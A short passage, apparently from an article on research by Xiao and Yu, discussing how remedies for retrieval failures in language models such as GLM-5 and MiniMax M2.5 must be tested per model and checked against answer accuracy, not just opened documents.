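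Xiao and Yu hypothesize that each remedy should match the step at fault, and they say the idea needs broader testing. It fits the models that had failed to find or open the evidence. But GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 had both lost accuracy after opening the documents, and the same instruction helped GLM-5 and harmed MiniMax M2.5. A developer who knows the step at fault therefore still has to try the remedy on the model in question and check its answers. Counting only opened documents would have made the instruction look useless for GLM-5 and helpful for MiniMax M2.5.
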